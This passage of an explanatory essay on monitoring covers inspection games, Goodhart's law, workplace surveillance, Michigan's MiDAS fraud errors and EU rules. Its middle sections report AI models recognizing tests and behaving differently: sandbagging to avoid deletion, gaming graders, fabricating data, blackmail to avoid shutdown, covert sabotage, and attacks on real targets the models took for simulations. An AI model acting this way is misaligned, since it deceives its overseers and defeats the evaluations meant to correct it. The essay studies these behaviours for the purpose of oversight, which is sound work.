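Breaking the rule is therefore worthwhile unless *q* is above 0.1. For a gain *G* and a penalty *P*, the cutoff is *G*/(*G* + *P*), the same form as a bank's threshold for refusing a payment.

If an inspection detects half of violations, the employer has to inspect more than 20 percent of cases. If it detects only 5 percent, even inspecting every case is not enough, because *q* is then 0.05 and the employee can still expect to gain 5. The employer would need better inspections or a penalty above 190.

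Raising the penalty is often cheaper, but it may not reduce violations. In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989), the political scientist George Tsebelis criticized analysts who treat a thinking opponent as a fixed risk, like the weather. He pointed out that inspectors respond to incentives too.

Suppose each inspection costs the employer 1, each missed violation costs it 40, and catching a violation prevents the loss. If an inspection detects half of violations, it saves an average of 20 when there is a violation, so inspecting is worthwhile only if more than 5 percent of cases involve one. Below that rate, the employer stops checking and breaking the rule becomes attractive again. Above that rate, the employer checks every case and employees stop breaking the rule. Neither side can gain by changing its behavior when 5 percent of cases involve a violation and the employer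 inspects 20 percent of cases.

The table shows how this balance responds to a single change.

| Change | Cases inspected | Cases with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 5% |
| Penalty rises from 90 to 190 | 10% | 5% |
| Inspections detect 80% of violations, up from 50% | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| An inspection costs 0.5 instead of 1 | 20% | 2.5% |
| A missed violation costs the employer 80 instead of 40 | 20% | 2.5% |

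The higher penalty halves checking and leaves violations unchanged. Violations might fall for a while, because real inspectors take time to notice that they can check less. But the model suggests that harsher penalties affect inspection more than conduct, and that violations fall when inspectors lose more by missing one. Britain's reimbursement rule gave banks this second kind of incentive.

The result changes if the employer can publicly commit to an inspection rate. If it promises to inspect 21 percent of cases and keeps its promise, anyone who commits a violation can expect to lose more than they gain. The employer then pays 0.21 per case for inspections and loses nothing to violations, whereas the earlier balance cost it an average of 2 per case. A higher penalty now helps, because it lowers the rate the employer has to promise.

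Keeping the promise to inspect is difficult because inspectors find nothing once everyone complies. A manager who sees a year of clean results will be tempted to cut the inspection budget. A law, a contract or a separately funded inspection team can make such cuts harder.

The inspection game also assumes that the monitored party cares about the penalty. AI models sometimes act as if they do. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 test in which OpenAI's model o3 found a note saying that developers would delete models with high scores on a chemistry test. It worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score. But when OpenAI monitored its coding agents, it mostly found an obsession with completing the task, which a threatened penalty might not affect. Unlike employers, developers can also retrain the model to behave differently.

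### When people adjust to the rule

A monitored party can also change how it looks to the monitor. In the model from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016), an organization publishes a rule for sorting people, and each person then decides whether altering the features the rule uses is worth the effort or expense.

Suppose an online marketplace scores sellers on how established their accounts look and offers instant payouts to anyone with at least 50 points. At first the rule works perfectly, because every honest seller scores 50 or more and every fraudster scores less. But sellers can buy extra points for 1 each, and instant payouts are worth 10 to them. Once fraudsters know the rule, those with more than 40 points will buy enough to reach 50.

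The marketplace can anticipate this and raise the threshold to 60. A fraudster with 49 points would then need 11 more, which isn't worth the cost. But honest sellers with scores in the fifties would have to buy points too. If fraudsters can get points at half price, the marketplace would have to raise the threshold to about 70 to keep them out. Those honest sellers would then give up, so no single threshold would separate the two groups.

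The harm from the adjustment depends on what raises the score. Customers benefit when sellers can raise their scores by shipping on time, even if the sellers' motives are bad, but not when sellers can do it by buying fake reviews.

Scores can lose their meaning even when nobody sets out to deceive. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control, an idea now called Goodhart's law. He was writing about monetary policy, but the law also applies to tests of AI models. If a developer keeps adjusting a model until it passes a test, the model may end up behaving better in general or only on things that look like the test, and the score is the same either way. *where we are on evaluation awareness* warns that training on evaluations reinforces the patterns that developers are trying to measure.

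Economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) considers employers who can't observe ability directly and rely on education instead. Education is a useful signal if less able applicants find it so much harder to acquire that it isn't worthwhile for them. Similarly, a signal of trustworthiness must be harder for dishonest people to produce than for honest ones, by enough to deter the dishonest.

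Suppose an employer's trust is worth 10 to an employee. An honest employee sacrifices 2 in extra effort to behave well for a year. A habitual thief also sacrifices 10 in thefts, for a total of 12, so only the honest employee finds good conduct worthwhile. But a patient thief who sees nothing worth stealing this year also sacrifices only 2, so the employer can't use good conduct to tell him from an honest employee. Most of the North Korean workers sacrificed even less, because good conduct earned the salaries that the scheme existed to collect.

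Spence's condition also explains why AI has weakened faces, voices and photographed documents as evidence. Software made them easier for impostors to produce but no easier for honest people. Amazon's contractor, by contrast, couldn't easily have removed the delay in his keystrokes, however much he spent.

### Measuring whether a model recognizes a test

The main worry about strategic behavior in AI models is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test will look safer than it is. OpenAI writes that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of behavioral tests.

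The simplest way to measure whether a model recognizes a test is to count how often it mentions that it might be in one. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models act as research assistants inside an AI company and gave them opportunities to sabotage safety research. A language model searched the transcripts for such mentions, and people reviewed what it found. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility in 36.3 percent of cases when it could reason first, compared with 17.1 percent for an early version of Opus 4.5.

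These rates haven't risen steadily with newer models. *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* reproduces later AISI figures of 0 percent for Opus 4.6, 17 percent for Mythos Preview and 21.3 percent for Opus 4.7. The tests differ, though, and a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

Researchers can instead ask the model directly. According to O'Brien, Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 percent of the time when AISI asked, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Its predecessor identified tests 72 percent of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11 percent of interactions. Counting disclosures alone would have suggested that the problem was shrinking, even though the newer model recognized tests more often. A direct question may draw a model's attention to signs it would otherwise have ignored, so the gap between recognition and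 disclosure doesn't necessarily mean that Opus 4.6 was hiding anything.

A more difficult method is to examine the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses a linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in the numbers a model computes as it reads. In all six models tested, the probe distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance but far from perfectly, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. The probe may partly have detected differences in wording that the models never connected with testing.

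Anthropic has an imperfect tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences, and it used this tool on transcripts from an early version of Mythos 5.1. In one, a simulated user became heavily dependent on the model over many months, and the model kept directing the user toward friends, family and a therapist. Nobody had mentioned grading, but the translations described the conversation as an exercise in maximizing a score. The model behaved well, so the transcript alone would have given no reason to doubt it. Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged most of the transcripts, so they don't show how common this is.

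Anthropic has since reported how often awareness of a test seemed to affect each model, and cheema (2026) examines these rates in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. A Claude-based investigator reviewed transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit with tools for reading internal activity, and another model scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test seemed to shape a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

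As cheema points out, those figures don't show whether awareness improved or worsened the model's choices, or by how much. A model that behaves a little more politely in 43 percent of tests is a much smaller problem than one that hides serious misconduct in 5 percent.

### When awareness improves behavior

To measure the effect, researchers have to change a model's awareness and see whether its behavior changes. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this by adding one sentence to the start of a task on which models often cheat. The sentence told the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior.

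Anthropic has instead tried to suppress awareness with a method called steering. Researchers find a pattern of internal activity associated with being tested, then push the model's activity away from it during the audit. The table combines results from both methods. The steering figures measure how often the model misbehaved in the audit and come from the summary of Anthropic's system cards in *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?*

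| Model | Method | Misbehavior with more awareness | Misbehavior with less awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | Added sentence | 7% | 34% |
| Fable 5.1 | Added sentence | 53% | 57% |
| Opus 4.6 | Steering | 8% | 17.5% |
| Opus 4.7 | Steering | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Mythos Preview | Steering | 1.6% | 2.2% |

The change in Fable 5.2 is large enough that a developer who tested only with the added sentence would underestimate cheating by a factor of five. But this result comes from a single task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. An explicit statement about a benchmark is also a stronger cue than most tests contain.

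Fable 5.2 cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grading system, although its cheating rate was near zero on almost all of peralice's other tasks, which contained deliberate temptations to cheat. It also misdescribed some of its solutions, and peralice thinks it lies and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5. Goodhart's law would predict this if training had mainly taught the model to avoid recognizable traps, but one ordinary task is too little evidence to establish that.

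Steering results are also hard to interpret because pushing on a model's internal activity can cause side effects, including misbehavior unrelated to awareness. Steering also leaves much of the awareness in place, so the true effect could be larger than the table suggests. In one very unrealistic setting, it reduced Opus 4.6's internal signs of awareness only from 98 to 62 percent.

Even so, steering can change how models compare. Without it, Opus 4.6 misbehaved in about 8 percent of cases and the older Opus 4.5 in about 12 percent. Under the steering that raised misbehavior most, the rates rose to 17.5 and 18 percent. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore have depended on the newer model recognizing the audit.

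Opus 4.7 changed little overall. Deception that nobody had asked for, such as fabricating data, increased the most but stayed below 2 percent. A speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an earlier experiment in which removing a model's reasoning about being tested also increased covert misbehavior.

### When awareness makes behavior worse

What kind of test a model thinks it faces can matter as much as whether it recognizes that something is artificial. Google DeepMind's *models may behave worse when eval aware* examines three public sets of tests on which Gemini often behaves unethically. The first has 40 workplace scenarios. In one, an agent must complete a clinic's patient records before an audit, but some of the data is missing, and the agent can either admit this or invent it. In the second, the model must guess a number using unreliable hints, though it could open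 a file that contains the answer. In the third, the model can avoid deletion by blackmailing an executive.

A language model read Gemini's reasoning and identified the runs in which Gemini clearly treated the scenario as artificial. Gemini behaved unethically almost as often in those runs as it did overall, but the rate depended on how it described the scenario. It avoided unethical actions when it described a trap, and took fewer of them when it described a safety test. It took more when it described a puzzle, a test of skill or a simulation without real consequences. In one run it wrote that it faced a classic AI ethics test, then falsified data anyway while praising the "incredibly clever puzzle."

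Google DeepMind doesn't claim that these beliefs caused the behavior. Gemini may have chosen first and explained afterward, as Mythos 5 may have done when it talked of simulations. Anthropic has found cases in which Mythos 5.1's internal activity suggested that it had chosen a harmful action before reasoning about whether to take it. Google DeepMind doubts that Gemini planted the puzzle explanation to excuse itself, because most tests score only actions, so the model fails them whatever reason it gives.

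Other models show a similar pattern. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* finds that Qwen3-32B was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with a request when its reasoning treated it as a test of ability rather than a test of its limits. Suppressing all awareness of being tested could therefore make a model more compliant in some runs and less compliant in others.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) provides a weaker comparison. The researchers put each of 12 models in charge of a simulated research project whose aim the model had objected to. In 12 of 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the project in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. These numbers are too small to show whether suspicion made any difference, and the researchers had searched for scenarios that provoked such behavior.

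This pattern matters because developers sometimes treat the rate of misconduct in a test as a minimum for real use. That holds only if awareness of being tested never makes behavior worse. If it sometimes does, the real rate could be higher or lower than the test rate. For example, a model that cheats when it thinks it is playing a game may be honest in real work, but it may also cheat on real tasks that resemble a game.

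An AI agent that mistakes reality for a game can do serious harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of AISI's 43 runs of a hacking exercise, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was its usual practice at the time. According to *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?*, the agents sometimes appeared to think the people they attacked were simulated or part of the test, as in the earlier incidents.

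People disagree about whether an agent that treats a real system as a simulation is making an honest mistake. *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* argues that consistently forming convenient beliefs against strong evidence is an alignment failure, even when the model sincerely holds them. In practice, a monitor needs to know whether the belief will recur, because an agent that repeatedly treats real systems as simulations is dangerous whatever its intentions.

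### Random checks and secret criteria

Random checks prevent a strategic agent from timing its misconduct for when nobody is looking. If an employer inspects every Monday, a thief can steal on Tuesday without risk. Giving each workday a one-in-five chance of inspection makes the risk the same every day, with the same number of inspections on average. A random sample also gives an unbiased estimate of how common misconduct is, at least for the kinds an inspection can detect.

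But randomness doesn't help if the agent can recognize the check. Suppose an AI agent misbehaves in 10 percent of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognizes 80 percent of tests, developers will measure a misconduct rate of 2 percent, however randomly they schedule the tests. They could correct for this if they knew the recognition rate, but the corrected figure depends heavily on that rate. A measured rate of 2 percent implies an actual rate of 10 percent if the agent recognizes 80 percent of tests, and 40 percent if it recognizes 95 percent.

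When real work is reviewed at random, the monitored party can't tell from the work itself whether somebody will later read the transcript. Software can already read every transcript, so random selection is most useful for deciding which ones people should also read. If reviewers read only the transcripts that the software flags, they won't find the problems it misses.

Organizations can also keep their criteria secret, which makes it harder to adjust to a rule as sellers did in the marketplace example. But every approval or refusal reveals something about the rule, so anyone who can make many attempts can learn a good deal about it. Public tests of AI models are even harder to protect. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) found cases in which the model recognized a public benchmark and obtained its answers.

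Secrecy also weakens deterrence. In the inspection game, an employee decides whether to cheat based on the inspection rate she expects, so a secret rate of 30 percent won't deter someone who assumes it is 5 percent. Honest people find it harder to follow a rule they can't see. An organization can often get most of the benefits of both secrecy and openness by publishing its rules and the share of cases it checks, while keeping the timing and exact thresholds private.

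### More realistic tests

Souly and colleagues tried to make tests harder to recognize. They had a language model summarize tasks from records of AISI staff using Anthropic's coding agent, then ran the same tasks in a simulated workplace built to resemble the real one. Given one real and one simulated transcript, most models did worse than chance at identifying the simulation, and the best was right 62 percent of the time.

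Even in the improved workplace, the models still recognized the sabotage scenarios as tests. The remaining clue was the task itself. Few users ask a model to help remove its own objections to retraining, so such a request suggests a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise finds that awareness depends more on how plausible the task is than on how realistic the scenario looks.

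Test scenarios that look artificial may be hard to avoid. Google DeepMind reports that it is very difficult to get a model to do anything alarming without some drama in the scenario, and drama makes the scenario look artificial. The most realistic examples started from odd behavior that users had reported, but most of those had innocent explanations, such as an ambiguous instruction.

Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models they tested. They acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident that it wouldn't be caught, which is also the patient agent's policy. More realistic tests make it harder for a model to be that confident, but finding no sabotage still can't rule this policy out.

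Models therefore need monitoring after release as well as testing before it. O'Brien recommends stronger safeguards after release, better access for outside evaluators, and rules to keep models' reasoning readable. Monitoring real use can also miss things, but it doesn't require inventing a temptation to misbehave that the model finds convincing. When Anthropic used Mythos 5.1 internally, its monitors found the model working around safeguards in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs they checked. They found no long-term deception, though a monitor may miss deception more easily than a clumsy shortcut.

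### Checking results and limiting damage

A strategic agent can adjust its manner and stated reasons more easily than its results. If an employer pays a contractor for working software, independent tests are harder to game than a count of hours at the keyboard. Testing the software also reduces the problem described by Goodhart's law, because the measure is closer to what the employer wants.

Checking results can still miss how somebody achieved them. In some of Anthropic's coding tests, the solution was already in the files, and Mythos 5.1 used it without telling the user 70.1 percent of the time. The code worked, so it would have passed a check on the result. Other results appear too late to help, as when a victim discovers an investment scam a year later, and stolen secrets may never produce a visible result.

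Limiting what one action can do doesn't require the monitor to judge anyone's intentions. In the earlier inspection game, deterring a theft worth 10 required a 10 percent chance of catching the thief. With the same penalty, deterring a theft worth 1,000 would require a chance above 92 percent, which few monitors can achieve. An employer that caps each transfer at 10 needs only the original 10 percent.

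A cap also gives the monitor more chances to catch a thief. A thief who wants 1,000 now has to make 100 transfers. Even if the monitor has only a 5 percent chance of catching each transfer, independently of the others, the chance that all 100 get through is about 0.6 percent. The thief can no longer wait for a single opportunity, so a clean record becomes informative again.

The calculation fails if the monitor has a blind spot, because it may then miss all 100 transfers for the same reason. The employer has to limit the total as well as each transfer. The €95 million left Fideuram in a series of payments, so a cap on each one might only have made the series longer. A second approver who checks large totals through a separate channel would have given the bank another chance to stop the fraud.

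### The value of constant good behavior

An agent that can never tell when the monitor is watching must always behave well to keep its record clean. This benefits an employer even if the agent's motives are bad. A clerk who would steal if it were safe, but can never tell when it is, processes invoices as accurately as an honest clerk.

Uncertainty can produce some of this benefit with AI models. If the earlier agent, which misbehaves in 10 percent of the situations it takes to be real, mistakes 30 percent of real tasks for tests, its rate of misconduct in real use falls to 7 percent. Models do make this kind of mistake. When Souly and colleagues asked models about everyday coding work, the models classified real and simulated sessions as tests at similar rates. But the mistake helps only if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. A model that behaves worse when it suspects a puzzle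 or a simulation would do more harm.

Good behavior at work is also little comfort if the harm lies elsewhere, as it did with the North Korean workers' wages.

The arrangement lasts only as long as the agent sees no safe opportunity to misbehave. Employers usually give people more access as their track records grow, and companies do the same with AI agents that have performed well. If they also relax the monitoring, a patient agent may get the opportunity it was waiting for.

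## What the surveillance costs

An employer that never relaxes its monitoring denies a patient thief the opportunity he is waiting for, but it must also keep watching everyone else. The employer pays for the software and for staff to review its alarms. The people it watches lose privacy, and some change their behavior despite having done nothing wrong. A few are falsely accused and can lose a job, a bank account or a home as a result.

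The organization's own spending is the easiest cost to see because it appears in a budget. Most of it goes on reviewing alarms. If each took ten minutes to review (an invented figure), the 500,000 vetting alerts that Jamison reports for one quarter at the Department of Homeland Security would occupy about 160 people full time. The harm from monitoring falls mainly on people who had no say in the decision to monitor them. An organization that counts only its own spending will therefore tend to monitor more than it would if it also had to pay for that harm.

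### Effects on workers

Electronic performance monitoring uses software to record how much people work and how well. In *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, Ravid, White and colleagues (2023) combined 94 samples with about 23,000 workers. They found essentially no relationship between monitoring and performance, with a correlation of −0.01 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.11.

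A correlation of 0.11 is small. If half of a large group of workers were monitored, a randomly chosen monitored worker would report more stress than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the two groups did not differ. But this is an average, so monitoring could still make people miserable in a few workplaces.

In *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*, Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) reached similar results from 70 samples. Monitoring had a correlation of 0.11 with stress, −0.10 with job satisfaction and −0.01 with performance. Monitored workers also did slightly more to harm their employers, such as stealing or wasting time, with a correlation of 0.09. The two analyses draw on much of the same research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

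Both reviews mostly concern monitoring for productivity. A company that searches its logs for signs of file theft isn't trying to make its staff work faster, so the lack of a performance gain is no argument against searching them. The effects on stress and misconduct are more relevant, since monitoring that encouraged theft would partly defeat its own purpose.

In *Stripped of agency* (2023), Thiel, Bonner and colleagues tested whether monitoring can encourage rule-breaking. They surveyed more than 100 American employees and found that those who were monitored at work were more likely to report taking unapproved breaks, ignoring instructions, damaging property and stealing equipment. Since employers with more misconduct might simply monitor more, the researchers then gave about 200 other employees tasks with an opportunity to cheat, and told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance.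 Those employees cheated more than the other half.

The researchers' proposed explanation is that monitored people feel less responsible for their own conduct because policing it has become somebody else's job. In the inspection game, a higher chance of getting caught reduces violations, but people in a short experiment have little to lose by getting caught, so the loss of responsibility probably outweighed the threat. An employee who might go to prison has much more to lose. Thiel told Brink News that the misconduct he studies ranges from sabotage and theft to lateness and slacking off, so an increase doesn't necessarily mean that more people are selling secrets.

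The effects of monitoring seem to depend on how an employer does it. An earlier version of *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, by Ravid, White and colleagues, found better attitudes where monitoring was more open and less invasive. Monitoring without a stated purpose was not associated with any gain in performance. Tech Newsday's *Surveillance In The Workplace Can Be Counterproductive, Study Shows* (2022) reports that a sense of fair treatment weakened the effect on rule-breaking in Thiel's research. *Surveilling Employees Erodes Trust*, by Thiel, McClean and colleagues (2024), describes two newer studies of how supervisors use the data. When supervisors used it to control people, performance fell and misconduct rose. The researchers contrast this with using the data to give feedback that helps people improve.

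The best evidence in favor of monitoring comes from call centers. Devasheesh Bhave's *The Invisible Eye?* (2014) followed employees over time and found that their calls were better when less time passed between assessments. Frequent assessment may have improved the calls, but the same assessments measured their quality, so employees may also have scored higher by learning what assessors listen for. Call centers are also unusually well suited to monitoring, because a supervisor who listens to a call hears most of the work.

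Random checks stop a strategic thief from choosing a safe moment, but *Workplace Surveillance*, a research summary from Ethical Systems, links continuous or unpredictable monitoring to worse employee attitudes. Keeping only the timing of checks secret should reduce this conflict.

### Changed behavior among the innocent

People may also avoid lawful activities because they expect somebody to misinterpret them. Lawyers call this a chilling effect, and it is hard to measure because it consists of things people didn't do.

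The best-known attempt is Jon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016). In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Penney compared traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics, such as car bombs and al-Qaeda, before and after that month. Traffic fell by between 20 and 30 percent, depending on the measure, and its trend changed from rising to falling. Other groups of articles showed no similar drop.

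Reading about car bombs is legal and usually innocent, so if surveillance caused the drop, nearly all the readers it deterred were harmless. But the design can't separate the effect of the revelations from that of other events that changed interest in terrorism around the same time. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably drew many readers to these articles shortly before the revelations, and traffic would have fallen again as the news faded. Comparing these articles with ones on other subjects doesn't rule this out. Page counts also can't show whether readers gave up on a subject or looked it up somewhere they felt safer.

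The same thing could happen at work without anyone noticing. An analyst who knows that software flags unusual file access may stop opening files outside her usual area. Her record would look cleaner, but she would miss the file that would have shown her a colleague's mistake.

### Michigan's automated fraud accusations

Michigan's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, after the financial crisis, and the state's auditor found that it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). The agency bought the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) partly to find fraud. In October 2013, MiDAS began deciding fraud cases by itself. It also searched claims from the previous six years.

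According to people who later sued, MiDAS compared claimants' reports with their employers'. When the two didn't match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account the person no longer used. They said that anyone who failed to answer in time was found to have committed fraud.

Some mismatches arose because employers reported wages by quarter and MiDAS could spread them evenly over all 13 weeks. Suppose someone earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other nine. The system would calculate that she had earned $400 every week, so she would appear to have worked while claiming to be unemployed.

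State law let the agency demand the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times their value, plus interest. Someone who had received $2,000 could owe $10,000 before interest. The state took money from wages and tax refunds. Carr reports that some people lost their homes or went bankrupt, and that some were still failing credit checks years later. The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so they could not appeal in time (summarized in Open Minds, *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud*, 2017).

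By August 2015 the system had produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases. An initial state review found that 93 percent of the cases it examined were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017). InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* explains that this rate applied to findings that no human had reviewed. At that point the state had confirmed more than 20,000 false findings and was still checking. Later accounts say about 40,000 people were wrongly accused.

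About 7 percent of the system's alarms were correct, a higher precision than that of many alarms companies use every day. The harm came from treating each alarm as proof and collecting the penalty before anyone had checked whether the alarm was correct.

Getting the money back took much longer than taking it. The agency stopped relying on the system alone in 2015. In 2017 it settled one lawsuit by agreeing to notify people of accusations and give them time to respond. Another lawsuit went to the Michigan Supreme Court, which ruled in 2022 that victims could seek damages. The State of Michigan (2022) then announced a $20 million settlement, and Bridge Michigan (2024) reports that a judge gave it final approval in January 2024, nearly nine years after the case began.

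About 3,200 people share that settlement, an average of $6,250 each before legal fees. It covers only people whose money or property the state first seized on or after March 9, 2015, roughly 8 percent of those wrongly accused. The state separately repaid money it had taken from others, but many of them spent it on the lawyers who had helped them appeal.

The agency that made the false accusations also paid billions of dollars to real fraudsters during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to Bridge Michigan. It has since agreed to spend $78 million on replacing MiDAS.

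### Lost accounts and unequal errors

A bank that wrongly closes an account can do similar harm on a smaller scale. The customer may miss a rent or loan payment, or not receive her wages. If the bank has also reported her to a shared fraud database, other banks may turn her away. Laws against tipping off suspected money launderers can stop a bank from explaining why it closed the account, which makes a mistake hard to challenge.

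Banks don't generally publish how many innocent customers' accounts they close. Project Hertha's simulation suggests what could happen if they acted on alerts alone. Closing every account that its best detector flagged would have cut off about 9,000 innocent customers to stop a similar number of criminals. The usual cost rule for refusing payments doesn't prevent this, because it counts the bank's loss when a customer leaves but not the harm to the customer, such as unpaid rent.

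Monitoring also wrongly flags people more often when their behavior is irregular. Suppose it falsely flags 1 percent of most employees each month, but 10 percent of those who work changing shifts, care for a sick relative or have a condition that varies from day to day. In a company of 1,000 with 50 such employees, those 50 would receive 5 of about 14.5 false alarms a month. The overall rate of 1.45 percent looks acceptable even though about a third of the false alarms fall on 5 percent of the staff.

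Behavioral monitoring can wrongly reject or flag disabled people. Someone with a constant tremor may type unusually but consistently, so a personal baseline would work well for her. Someone whose pain comes and goes has no single typing rhythm, so the software will either reject her on bad days or accept such a wide range of typing that an impostor could get in. People who use a screen reader or keyboard commands may barely move a mouse, which was one of the signs that Choudhary and colleagues' detectors used to identify AI agents. Everyone in that test used a mouse, so it didn't measure how often the detectors would mistake a disabled visitor for a program.

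An organization can find such differences only by measuring error rates for each group, which may require recording who has a disability. It could avoid keeping that record by letting anyone choose another way to prove who they are, such as a hardware key. Some impostors would choose it too, so the alternative has to be as secure as the check it replaces.

### Amazon's warehouse scanners

Europe's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires organizations to justify what they collect about people. A dispute over Amazon's French warehouses shows how hard it can be to decide how much collection is justified.

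Amazon's warehouse workers carry scanners that record each item they handle. One indicator flagged an item scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, since hurried workers make more mistakes. Another flagged any period of ten minutes or more without a scan, and a third covered pauses of one to ten minutes. Amazon kept all the data on every worker for 31 days.

France's data protection authority, CNIL, fined Amazon €32 million in December 2023. In its own account of the case, *Employee monitoring* (2024), CNIL objected that workers might have to justify any pause at any time. It accepted that Amazon needed live data to run its warehouses, but found that supervisors could coach and assess people with weekly totals instead of a month of detailed records. It also found that several people shared one weak password for the video surveillance software, which made it difficult to trace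 who had watched the workers.

Amazon appealed, and in December 2025 France's highest administrative court cut the fine to €15 million. According to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring*, the court disagreed with the regulator and found all three indicators lawful. It reasoned that the speed indicator was meant to catch errors, not set a pace, that ten minutes was a substantial pause, and that the third indicator covered only the time just before and after scheduled breaks. But it agreed with the regulator that Amazon had not shown why it needed to keep every indicator for 31 days, and called this serious negligence.

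### Automated decisions and the EU AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR also gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human review and contest the result. A law that authorizes such decisions must include its own safeguards.

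An organization can't necessarily avoid this rule by having a person approve whatever the computer recommends. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The rules may change, since the European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR, but the proposal was still going through the legislative process as of July 1, 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

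The EU AI Act adds rules that depend on a system's purpose. It bans some uses and classifies others as "high-risk," which means they are legal but the provider has to meet requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. The Act's *Annex III* lists the high-risk uses, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets that list. The table shows how the Act treats the kinds of monitoring in question.

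| Use of the system | Treatment | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring workers' emotions from their faces, voices or typing | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | February 2, 2025 |
| Monitoring or evaluating workers' performance or behavior | High-risk | December 2, 2027 |
| Protecting company property and nothing else | Not high-risk as worker monitoring, under the draft | |
| Deciding who gets, loses or must repay essential public benefits | High-risk | December 2, 2027 |
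| Detecting financial fraud | Exempt from the high-risk category for credit scoring | |

The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), gives the new date and explains that the technical standards were late.

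Under the EU's AI Act, a system's purpose can matter more than the data it uses. Software that checks a worker's typing only to confirm who she is does not count as high-risk remote identification. Under the Commission's guidelines, software may not use the same typing to infer her emotions at work, according to HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*. It may detect that she is tired, because fatigue is a physical state rather than an emotion.

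Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act's ban on inferring emotions also covers intentions, which matters for systems meant to detect thieves. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* reads the ban as covering only emotions, while the law firm Freshfields understands the Commission to include inferred intentions. The ban concerns inferences from biometric data such as a voice or a typing rhythm, so a system that only detects 2,000 copied files would fall outside it on either reading.

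Insider-threat software is harder to classify. The draft guidelines exclude systems that employers use only to protect property and company assets, but they also list "employee risk profiling" as an example of evaluating behavior. A system that gives each employee a risk score could fit both descriptions. If a manager later consults the score when deciding on a promotion, the employer can no longer claim that the system is used only to protect assets. The Commission promised final guidelines by the end of 2026.

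Banks have more freedom. The draft exempts a fraud detector from the credit-scoring category, even if a lender later uses its output to judge creditworthiness, as long as its main purpose is finding fraud. Money-laundering detection also falls outside the category unless it assesses creditworthiness. So a bank's system that can leave a customer without money for the weekend may face lighter duties under the AI Act than software that assigns shifts in a shop. A public agency that used something like MiDAS to reclaim benefits would probably face the stricter rules, because the entry on public benefits has no written exception for fraud.

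American rules vary by state and often require less. Since May 2022, New York has required private employers to tell new staff in writing if they monitor email, internet use or phone calls, and to have them acknowledge the notice. The law doesn't limit how much employers collect. Employees who dislike the monitoring can look for another job, though some will find that harder than others.

### When AI providers read users' sessions

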